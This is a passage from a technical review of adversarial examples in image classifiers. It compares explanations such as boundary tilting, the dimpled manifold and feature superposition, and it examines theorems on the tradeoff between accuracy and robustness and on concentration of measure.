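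Ordinary networks receive no constant pixels, and their filters pass over real image content everywhere. The filtering experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues is a closer comparison because the filtered images also had directions with no variation, but the boundary moved far away in those directions. A lack of variation therefore doesn't determine whether the boundary is close. The results may differ because a network can stop responding to high frequencies altogether, but usually can't stop responding to the added pixels without also losing the real ones that pass through the same filter weights.

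### Boundaries that run close to the data

Tanay and Griffin explain small margins by the tilt of the boundary. Photographs fill only a thin region of the space of possible images, so they vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can separate the photographs correctly and still tilt so far that it lies almost parallel to the region they fill. An attacker can then cross it with a small step in a direction of low variance.

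Suppose a linear classifier is applied to normally distributed data with variance 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in another. If the boundary tilts so that its perpendicular turns from 9° to 81° away from the first direction, towards the second, the predicted label changes for only 0.2% of the images. But the distance from a typical image to the boundary is roughly proportional to the cosine of that angle, so it shrinks by a factor of about 6. The gap between clean and adversarial accuracy can therefore grow a great deal while clean accuracy barely changes.

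Tanay and Griffin attribute the most extreme tilting to overfitting, where a classifier fits accidental details of its training images. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjecture that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. They found that the adversarial examples of networks trained against stronger attacks lay closer to the surface formed by real images.

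Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose a curved version in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They suggest that training first pulls the boundary close to the surface on which natural images lie, then makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that each training image falls on the correct side. The shortest path from an image to the boundary would then leave the surface at a right angle and end where there are no natural images, which would explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise.

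This model gives another explanation of the mislabelled-image experiment. Suppose the boundary runs a distance s below the cats and s above the dogs. An attack moves each cat down by 2s and each dog up by 2s, and the cats are then labelled "dog" and the dogs "cat". A new network trained on these images has to place its boundary above the lowered cats and below the raised dogs. If it again leaves a distance of s, its boundary lies where the first one did, so it classifies unaltered cats and dogs correctly. Shamir and colleagues consider this explanation compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues, with non-robust features corresponding to directions off the surface.

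To test the model, Shamir and colleagues approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. For CIFAR-10, the autoencoder used 128 dimensions. Attacks restricted to the surface needed perturbations with an average length of 1.87, about 6.2 times as long as unrestricted attacks needed. Attacks restricted to directions off the surface needed perturbations only 1% longer than unrestricted attacks did.

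This is weaker support than it looks, because a random subspace would give a similar result. Fawzi and colleagues proved a rule for flat boundaries, by which restricting an attack to 128 random dimensions out of 3,072 should make the perturbation √(3072/128) = 4.9 times as long. On ImageNet the measured ratio was 5.7, and the rule gives 6.5. On MNIST the ratio was 3.6 and the rule gives 7.0, so the boundary was closer along the surface than it would be in a random subspace. The boundary does lie close to images in directions off the surface, but mainly because nearly all directions are off the surface. Only the CIFAR-10 result suggests that the boundary is closer in those directions than their number alone would explain.

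### Features that share directions

Newer work looks for the cause inside the network. A layer with 100 units has only 100 perpendicular directions, but it may need to represent many more features than that. It can do so by giving them directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. If feature i has direction vᵢ (of length 1) and strength aᵢ, the network reads the strength of feature j as

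aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The sum is interference from the other features. It is small for normal images, in which few features are active at once, but an attacker can make it large. Suppose 400 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.01 is a perturbation of length 0.2 in feature strengths, and it raises the reading of the target feature by 0.4. Raising the target feature directly by 0.4 would take a perturbation twice as long.

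Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task where they could calculate the best attack. Small linear networks had to represent evidence about many classes in fewer dimensions than there were classes. With 90 classes and 30 dimensions, the perturbations found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the calculated ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any perturbation budget tested.

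Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. From the overlaps between classes in that layer, they predicted how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. The network with the two-dimensional layer had 58.7% clean accuracy, compared with 89.3% for the other. Interference between classes in the last layer therefore explains the direction of attacks much better in heavily compressed networks than in more accurate ones. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary. Interference in earlier layers could still matter, but it is harder to measure because nobody knows in advance which features those layers represent.

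Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Increasing superposition in small artificial networks generally made them more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in real ImageNet networks, so they measured it indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks also made 2.8 times as many features active in the final stage of a network. Both results fit their explanation, but neither shows that reducing superposition in a real network would narrow the gap between its clean and adversarial accuracy.

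### What each account predicts about the gap

| Account | What should narrow the gap | Expected effect on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Training that discourages the use of fragile features | Usually a loss, because these features help on unaltered images |
| Boundary tilting | Stronger regularisation, meaning penalties that keep the classifier simple | Little or no loss, where overfitting caused the tilt |
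| Dimpled manifold | Deeper dimples, which adversarial training produces | A loss, because the boundary has to turn more sharply |
| Interference | Fewer features per dimension | A loss, unless the network is larger |

Overfitting is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on adversarial perturbations, and it classified new images better than it could have if the perturbations exploited only accidents of the training set. Regularisation can also have the opposite effect from the one Tanay and Griffin expect. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in vision transformers without a narrow layer. The number of dimensions needed to describe most of the variation in the networks' internal activity fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual attack effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This suggests that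 strong regularisation can increase interference, although the correlation describes the direction of attacks, not the size of the gap.

The prediction of sharper turns is hard to reconcile with the flattening near images that Paiton and colleagues measured. The two could both be right if the turns lie further from the images, like the extra folds that the results of Kienitz and colleagues suggest. Shamir and colleagues also expect adversarial training to change little about the boundary except to deepen its dimples. But adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 networks that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues studied largely ignore high-frequency features they had previously used, which fits the account based on non-robust features better.

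## Whether image data force a conflict between accuracy and robustness

If two images from different classes lie within 2ε of each other, an attacker who can change each image by up to ε can move both to their midpoint. A classifier gives that point only one label, so it misclassifies at least one of the two images under attack. If the data contained many such pairs, no training method could remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

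In the striped example of Zhang and colleagues, the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε, and the data consist entirely of such pairs. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error, follows the stripes exactly and is wrong on every input under attack, whereas a constant classifier is wrong on only half.

No classifier can have an adversarial error below 1/2 here, because each input has a partner with the opposite label exactly ε away. But this requires ε to be as large as the stripe width. When ε is a tenth of the width, the Bayes classifier's adversarial error is only about 20%, and following the stripes is better than ignoring them.

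### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a less contrived example in which accuracy and robustness conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d other features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature towards the wrong label, and the average then has the right sign only 0.1% of the time. The same budget is far too small to flip x₁, so a classifier that uses x₁ alone has 95% accuracy on both clean and adversarial inputs.

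The theorem covers every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then at any ℓ∞ budget of 2η or more

adversarial accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the right-hand side is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% adversarial accuracy, a gap of at least 80 points. The limit is 76% at 96% clean accuracy and 95% at 95% clean accuracy. The x₁ classifier reaches this last limit. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the limit by 19 points.

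The proof considers one attack, which shifts every weak feature by 2η towards the wrong label. The weak features then have exactly the distribution they would have if the label were −y, so no classifier can tell that an attack has taken place. Let A be the probability that the classifier contradicts both x₁ and the weak features when they indicate the same label. Let B be the probability that it sides with x₁ when they indicate different labels. On clean inputs the weak features always come from the true class, so

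clean error = pA + (1 − p)B

Under attack they come from the wrong class, and the classifier is right only if it sides with a correct x₁ or contradicts all the evidence when x₁ is wrong:

adversarial accuracy = pB + (1 − p)A

As the classifier sides with x₁ more often, its adversarial accuracy rises p/(1 − p) times as fast as its clean error. Raising A adds less adversarial accuracy for the same increase in clean error, because p is at least 1/2. Adversarial accuracy therefore can't exceed p/(1 − p) times the clean error.

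The result depends on the assumption that whenever x₁ is wrong, the attacker can completely rewrite all the evidence for the true label. The conflict would disappear if p were 1, because the x₁ classifier would then be perfect, or if an attack left some trace in the weak features. In Nakkiran's similar task, for example, every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1, so rounding undoes the attack.

The equivalent claim for photographs is that some contain no sign of their class that survives a change of 8/255. In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, the original label no longer fit about a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 images, which suggests that such photographs may exist but are a minority. Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, and suggest that the networks may do better because they use fragile features that people ignore.

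"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" also looks for the same pattern in real images. A linear classifier was trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, first using only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label and then using weaker ones as well. Beyond a certain point, the additional pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered adversarial accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of a larger network was 92.2% after standard training, and 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% after adversarial training at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. On MNIST, adversarial training at a budget of 0.1 did not reduce clean accuracy. These results are consistent with the theorem, but a training method that simply works less well at larger budgets would produce the same figures on CIFAR-10.

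### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that image data do not force a conflict between accuracy and robustness. They call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and prove that for any such distribution, some classifier makes no errors at radius r.

Their classifier measures the distance from an input x to each class i, meaning to the nearest point that can occur in that class, and divides it by r:

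fᵢ(x) = dist(x, class i) / r

The classifier predicts the class with the smallest value. For an input from class y, f_y is 0 and every other value is at least 2. A perturbation shorter than r changes each distance by less than r, and therefore each value by less than 1. So f_y stays below 1, the other values stay above 1, and the prediction doesn't change. The values also change by at most 1/r per unit of distance, so the classifier is smooth in the sense that its local Lipschitz constant is limited.

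Yang and colleagues then measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest images from different classes in four datasets. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Closest pair, both in training set | Closest pair, one in test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
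| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All these distances exceed 2ε. In CIFAR-10, even the closest training images from different classes differ by 54 colour steps in at least one pixel, so r is 27 steps, compared with a budget of 8. The classes would also be separated at larger budgets in common use, such as 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on ImageNet. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out the only exceptions, which were a handful of duplicate images with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. Kienitz and colleagues found an ℓ2 distance of 1.375 between the closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes, and half of that, 0.69, also exceeds the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

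These measurements describe samples, and in high dimensions even overlapping classes produce well-separated samples. Suppose we draw 10,000 inputs from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with the numbers used above. Two inputs differ by a random amount in each of the 10,000 weak features, and the largest difference almost certainly exceeds 4 for every pair. That is more than thirty times 2ε, which is 0.12 here. For CIFAR-10, the closest pair is only 3.4 times 2ε apart. By this test the artificial classes look far better separated than the photographs, yet the theorem still rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust on them.

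Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation in a sample does not prove separation in the distribution, but they expect close pairs to be rare because none turned up in the test sets. They also point out that the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues is not r-separated, since normal distributions extend without limit and x₁ is sometimes wrong. The theorem, they add, requires a budget of at least twice the weak features' offset, η, whereas usual budgets are much smaller than r. But this compares different quantities, because the theorem's budget must be at least the difference between class averages, while the measured r is half the distance between individual images. Two classes can have nearly equal averages in every feature even though no two of their members are close.

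### From a classifier that exists to one that training finds

The classifier in the proof is defined using every image that could occur in each class. If it is built from only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour rule on raw pixels, which is much less accurate on photographs than a neural network. The separation between classes therefore does not establish whether a network can learn a robust classifier from examples.

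Yang and colleagues compared several training methods to find out where trained networks fall short. The table shows results for four of them on CIFAR-10, under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.031. The adversarial accuracies on training images are calculated from the differences they report. The last column shows the fastest change in the network's outputs that a search found near each test image, averaged over the test images.

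| Training | Training images: clean | Training images: adversarial | Test images: clean | Test images: adversarial | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.00% | 0.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 426 |
| Gradient regularisation | 94.90% | 25.26% | 80.74% | 21.32% | 29 |
| Adversarial | 99.84% | 93.45% | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26 |
| TRADES | 98.93% | 91.23% | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13 |

Accuracy and robustness barely conflict on the adversarially trained network's own training images, where its clean accuracy is nearly perfect and its adversarial accuracy is only 6.4 points lower. On test images the gap is 40 points, and clean accuracy is 10 points below the standard network's. So the network had enough capacity to be both accurate and robust on 50,000 photographs, but what it learned did not carry over to new ones. Smoothness alone doesn't explain the difference between methods. Gradient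 regularisation, which penalises steep changes in the loss, made the network almost as smooth as adversarial training did, but gave it only half the adversarial accuracy.

Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random units during training so that a network relies less on any one of them. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its adversarial accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Because both improved, the original network was not at a limit set by the data. On CIFAR-10, the best TRADES network gained only 0.2 points of clean accuracy and 3.7 points of adversarial accuracy, and it remained about 9 points less accurate on clean images than a standard network. Dropout also slightly lowered the adversarial accuracy of the adversarially trained network. Poor generalisation clearly accounts for part of the conflict, but these experiments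 can't show that it accounts for all of it.

If the classes are separated, a robust and accurate classifier exists. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, studied how large a network must be to represent it. About N × d parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, are enough for a network to be robust on N separated training examples in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 150 million. To be robust on new examples, a network may need a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d. This holds for arbitrarily small perturbation budgets, and even for some tasks in which a single flat boundary separates the classes perfectly.

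A flat boundary can separate two classes without being robust, because points on opposite sides may lie very close to it but far from each other. A robust boundary then has to bend around these points, and in high dimensions there is room for an enormous number of bends. Li and colleagues show that the required network size is exponential only in k if the data lie on a k-dimensional surface. They conjecture that adversarial accuracy on test images is low because of limits on what networks of practical size can represent, not because of faulty training algorithms. However, their lower bounds on size are for the worst distributions that meet their conditions, and nobody has shown that photographs follow such a distribution.

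Learning a robust classifier can also take more examples than learning an accurate one. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers classes that a flat boundary can separate with a margin of r but no larger. Many flat boundaries then classify clean inputs perfectly, but only one is also perfectly robust, and the number of examples needed to find it grows with the dimension.

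### Classes that blend into each other

Some photographs are ambiguous, so the true classes may overlap even if no overlap appears in any dataset. An overlap always produces some gap between clean and adversarial accuracy, but it need not reduce clean accuracy by much.

García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked out how the most robust boundary moves as the budget grows. With one input dimension, class 1 to the left of a boundary point b and class 0 to its right, the best position satisfies

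w₁ρ₁(b − ε) = w₀ρ₀(b + ε)

Here w₁ and w₀ are the shares of the two classes, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are their densities. When ε = 0, b is the Bayes boundary, where the two classes are equally likely.

Suppose 80% of the inputs belong to class 1, and both classes follow normal distributions with variance 1, with mean −1 for class 1 and +1 for class 0. The condition then gives b = 0.693/(1 − ε).

| Budget | Boundary | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Gap |
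|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Bayes, b = 0.69 | 88.8% | 87.2% | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | Most robust, b = 0.77 | 88.8% | 87.2% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | Bayes, b = 0.69 | 88.8% | 79.2% | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | Most robust, b = 1.39 | 86.3% | 81.4% | 4.9 |

At a budget of ε = 0.1, the most robust boundary lowers clean accuracy by only 0.04 points. Near the Bayes boundary both labels are almost equally likely, so moving the boundary a little hardly changes the number of errors. For small budgets the gap grows in proportion to ε, but the loss of clean accuracy grows only in proportion to ε². If the two classes were equally common, the boundary would not move, and the gap would exist without any loss of clean accuracy.

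In higher dimensions, the boundary's curvature also matters. García Trillos and Murray show that, for very small budgets ε, the most robust boundary changes as if each unit of its area were penalised in proportion to ε and the local data density. Robustness therefore favours shorter and smoother boundaries, which is consistent with the flattening that Paiton and colleagues measured after adversarial training.

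Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved limits on how far the most robust classifier's decision region can be from the Bayes region in any number of dimensions. The distance is at most of order ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most of order √ε if it has corners. They conclude that the conflict found in earlier theory comes from restricting classifiers to simple types, such as linear ones.

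That conclusion doesn't fit the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, whose proof covers classifiers of any complexity. The results are instead compatible because Morris and colleagues fix a distribution and let the budget shrink, whereas Tsipras and colleagues choose a distribution in which the given budget is already large enough to make one class's weak features look like the other's. The conflict also fades in the task of Tsipras and colleagues once the budget is far below η.

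The bound is also hard to apply to photographs. In the smooth case, the constant in front of ε grows in proportion to the number of dimensions d, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10, so the bound on the shift may exceed the whole range of pixel values. The version for finite data needs at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples, a number with nearly 7,000 digits at ε = 0.031.

Some of the loss in clean accuracy from robust training may be avoidable even where classes overlap. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives one-dimensional examples in which several classifiers share the lowest possible adversarial error but differ in clean error. A training method that minimizes only adversarial error does not favor the ones with lower clean error.

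### How much conflict remains with unlimited data

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) gives the most precise account so far of the conflict between accuracy and robustness when classes overlap. It defines a classifier's boundary susceptibility, B, as the probability that the classifier gives both labels somewhere within ε of an input. Unlike the gap, B includes inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, so it is the same as the margin curve of Göpfert and colleagues.

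Let E₀ be the classifier's clean error minus that of the Bayes classifier, and E_ε its adversarial error minus the same clean error of the Bayes classifier. Then for every classifier and every distribution with two classes,

½(E₀ + B) ≤ E_ε ≤ E₀ + B

If the classifier gives both labels within the attacker's reach of an input, the attack always succeeds. The Bayes classifier's chance of error at any input is at most 1/2, so the excess adversarial error at such an input is between 1/2 and 1. If the classifier gives only one label within reach, an attack cannot change its output. In the striped example, the Bayes classifier has E₀ = 0 and B = 1, while the constant classifier has E₀ = 1/2 and B = 0. Their excess adversarial errors are 1 and 1/2, which equal the upper bound in both cases.

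A classifier can reduce B by ignoring fine detail in the true boundary. Suppose one label becomes slightly more likely than the other over a stretch of width h. A classifier that ignores the change makes extra clean errors, while one that follows it creates boundary points that an attacker can exploit. Which choice adds less error depends on the smoothness β of the label's probability. The probability changes at most in proportion to distance when β = 1, but can change with the square root of distance when β = 1/2, which is much faster over short stretches. Ignoring the detail adds an error of about h^(β+1) and following it adds about ε, so ignoring it is better when h is below about ε^(1/(β+1)). For β = 1 and ε = 0.01, that width is 0.1, or ten times ε.

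Smoothness can differ between directions, and the roughest direction determines the cost of attacks. Let β₋ be the smoothness in that direction, and let α describe how rare ambiguous inputs are, with larger values meaning fewer of them. As long as αβ₋ is below 1, the best possible method has a worst-case excess adversarial error of order

n^(−β̄(1+α)/(2β̄+d)) + ε^(β₋(1+α)/(β₋+1))

where n is the number of training examples and β̄ is the harmonic mean of the smoothness across all d directions. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. With α = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, the second term is about 0.03 for β₋ = 1 and 0.1 for β₋ = 1/2, ignoring constants. Making every other direction smoother would speed up learning without changing the order of this cost.

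Zhang, Peng and Yang then limit how much clean error a method may add to that of the Bayes classifier, and ask how robust it can still be. Call this allowance a. With one dimension, β₋ = 1 and α = 1/2, the part of the adversarial error due to attacks is of order

- ε^(1/2), if a is below ε^(3/2)
- ε · a^(−1/3), if a is between ε^(3/2) and ε^(3/4)
- ε^(3/4), if a is above ε^(3/4)

Again ignoring constants, for ε = 0.01 this part is 0.1 when the allowance is below 0.001. It falls to about 0.05 when the allowance is 0.01 and to 0.03 when the allowance reaches 0.03. Beyond that, giving up more clean accuracy does not increase robustness further.

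The conflict grows slowly as data accumulate. In the example, the budget shrinks as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of examples. The lowest achievable excess adversarial error is then of order n^(−3/8), but a method that also learns the clean task at the fastest possible rate can only reach n^(−1/3). At n = 1,000,000, these are about 0.0056 and 0.01, a ratio of 1.8 up to constants. At a trillion examples, the ratio would be 3.2, although both errors would be far smaller.

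Photographs do not meet the assumptions behind these rates. The theory assumes that inputs fill the whole space of possible images, with a density nowhere close to zero, so random static would be about as common as pictures of cats. It also rules out the empty space between classes that Yang and colleagues believe exists. The rates describe the worst distribution in a broad family, so a particular distribution may involve much less conflict or none. The two-sided bound needs none of these assumptions and applies to photographs, but it doesn't determine how small E₀ and B can be made together.

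### Data with few underlying dimensions

Natural images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixel values. In *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021) cite estimates that MNIST images vary along about 14 dimensions, out of 784, and CIFAR-10 images along about 35, out of 3,072. They show that this kind of low-dimensional structure can eliminate the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

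In their main model, each image comes from a hidden list of k numbers, z, which follows a normal distribution with mean μ for one class and −μ for the other, and variance 1 in every direction. A matrix W turns z into d pixel values, x = Wz. (They also allow an increasing function to be applied to each pixel afterwards.) Let σ be the smallest factor by which W stretches any hidden direction. To move z by a distance s, an attacker must change the image by an ℓ2 distance of at least σs. If W stretches all directions equally and each pixel has unit variance around its class average, σ is √(d/k), so the gap of the Bayes classifier shrinks to zero at any fixed ℓ2 budget as d/k grows.

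With the CIFAR-10 figures, √(3072/35) is about 9.4. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of their range, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is about 2 in the model's units and can shift the hidden numbers by at most 0.21. If the Bayes classifier had 95% clean accuracy, its gap would be under 3 points. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74, which could shift the hidden numbers by up to 0.74 and produce a gap of up to 13 points. Both estimates are probably too low for real photographs, which would have a smaller σ because they vary much more in some directions than in others. Even so, the standard network that Paiton and colleagues measured had a gap of 95 points at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, far more than a model of this kind would make unavoidable.

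A classifier can be accurate on low-dimensional data without being robust. For linear classifiers, Javanmard and Mehrabi show that the gap depends on how much of the weight vector lies in directions along which the data never vary. That part of the vector has no effect on how clean images are classified, but an attacker can exploit it by changing images in those directions. Tanay and Griffin described the resulting decision boundary as tilted.

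Adversarial training removes the tilt in this model, because weights in those directions increase the loss under attack without improving any prediction. The resulting linear classifier's gap shrinks to zero under the same condition as the Bayes classifier's, although training does not require knowing W. Javanmard and Mehrabi also fitted a mixture of low-dimensional normal distributions to MNIST digits and calculated the Bayes classifier for the fitted distribution. Its gap vanished as they reduced the number of hidden dimensions. The fitted model produces recognisable digits, but nobody has a comparably exact model of photographs from which to calculate the smallest possible gap.

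## Whether high dimension forces images close to errors

Even if a classifier makes few mistakes, almost every image could still lie close to one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a region that contains 1% of the data can lie a short distance from nearly all the rest, an effect known as concentration of measure. If photographs are distributed this way, even a small clean error rate puts most images close to the decision boundary, and the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy can't close until almost all the clean errors are gone.

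On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the southern hemisphere and a strip reaching 0.1 beyond the equator cover 55% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, they cover all but about two points in 100 million. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so with n coordinates each one is typically about 1/√n, or 0.018 here. Nearly every point is therefore close to the equator, whichever direction we call north.

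The same is true of much smaller regions. On the globe, the average distance from a random point to a polar cap with 1% of the surface is 1.2. In 500 dimensions, a cap with the same share of the surface reaches almost down to the equator, and the average distance is only about 0.10. No region of the same size is farther away on average than a cap. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how slowly a region can grow when its border moves outwards.

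### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduces a classification task whose inputs are random points in 500 dimensions, half on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on, and it could do so without error by measuring the point's distance from the centre.

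Suppose a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, where p is at least 1/2. Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions the formula gives 0.10 for 99% accuracy and 0.14 for 99.9%. To double the distance from 0.10, a classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about two in a million.

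A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. A version of PGD then searched for errors while staying on the sphere, so the correct answer never changed. It found them at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

To compare networks with the bound, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 of them on this task, using three designs and training sets of different sizes. Whenever a network's error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance from the data to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for that error rate. This held for both an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters and a much simpler one.

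The theorem allows a classifier to make no errors at all. The decision boundary of the simplest network in the comparison was an ellipsoid. With unlimited training data, the network learned an ellipsoid that fitted entirely between the two spheres, so it made no errors. With a million training points, it made no errors on 20 million random points, but its boundary still cut through one of the spheres along most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes.

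*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) solves the same task almost perfectly with a modest amount of data, even under attack. High dimension helps the classifier here, because two random points on a sphere of radius r are then almost always about 1.41r apart. The inner sphere has radius 1, so linking every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41 joins its points into one cluster and leaves the outer points isolated.

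### Limits that apply even to perfect classifiers

Gilmer and colleagues' bound needs some clean errors to start from. Other theorems from the same year need none, but they assume that the data are spread out. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues treat an image as a point in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube. A random image from it is either already misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

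1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

For U = 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives 99.97%, even though opposite corners of the 3,072-dimensional cube are 55 apart. But a class with U = 1 is pure static. If every value in a class's images stayed within half its range, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18. Photographs are restricted much further because neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the theorem guarantees nothing for them at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The same formula holds for ℓ∞ budgets, where it guarantees nothing at 8/255 even for static. Shafahi and colleagues show that the ℓ∞ version can't be made much stronger.

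Shafahi and colleagues also show that adding pixels does not by itself make images easier to attack. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a two-by-two block of identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions and doubles every ℓ2 distance. The smallest perturbation that fools every possible classifier also doubles, so it stays the same relative to the image. Adversarially trained networks followed this prediction, but standard networks became more vulnerable on the enlarged digits. CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable than networks for digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although both kinds of image have about 3,100 dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater variety of photographs.

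Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that a generator makes each image from d hidden numbers, drawn from independent normal distributions. The generator must be smooth, so that moving the hidden numbers by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt. If a classifier assigns no class more than half of the images, the share of images whose label changes under some perturbation of length η or less is at least

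1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²))

At η = 2L the share is 83%. If images are scaled so that their typical length is about √d, then for L = 1 and d = 100 that perturbation is a fifth as long as a typical image. The number of hidden dimensions matters here, not the number of pixels. In Javanmard and Mehrabi's fitted model of handwritten zeros and sixes, the perturbation needed to fool the Bayes classifier on an example digit similarly fell from 22.6 with one hidden dimension to 11 with ten and 7 with a hundred.

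This theorem also applies to human vision. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi point out that if small perturbations can't fool people, photographs can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional. Using a trained generator with 100 latent dimensions, they also estimated that perturbations a tenth as long as the image would fool any classifier on at least a quarter of CIFAR-10 images. An adversarially trained network failed on a quarter of them with perturbations only 0.2% as long as the image, so the theorem's limit would allow margins about fifty times larger.

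### Why random tests miss nearby errors

High dimension explains how a classifier can seem stable when it isn't. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The median test accuracy was 95.8%, and attacks succeeded on 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image, up to five times as long as the adversarial one, and only 2.6% of these images were ever misclassified. For a standard ImageNet network, only 2.5% were misclassified, even with perturbations up to ten times as long.

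Sutton and colleagues prove that near a flat boundary, the chance that a random perturbation crosses it shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions, in line with the formula for Gaussian noise. The proof assumes a small margin between the images and the boundary. When the margin instead shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, random perturbations cause errors at a steady rate. High dimension therefore makes a nearby boundary hard to find with random tests, but this result does not explain why the boundary would be near.

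Flatness isn't the whole explanation either. On CIFAR-10, perturbations up to ten times as long as the adversarial one fooled the networks on 41% of the vulnerable images. If the boundary were flat and at the measured distance, we would expect this for about one image in 30,000. Either the attack missed shorter perturbations, or the boundary curves around many of the images.

### How concentrated real images are

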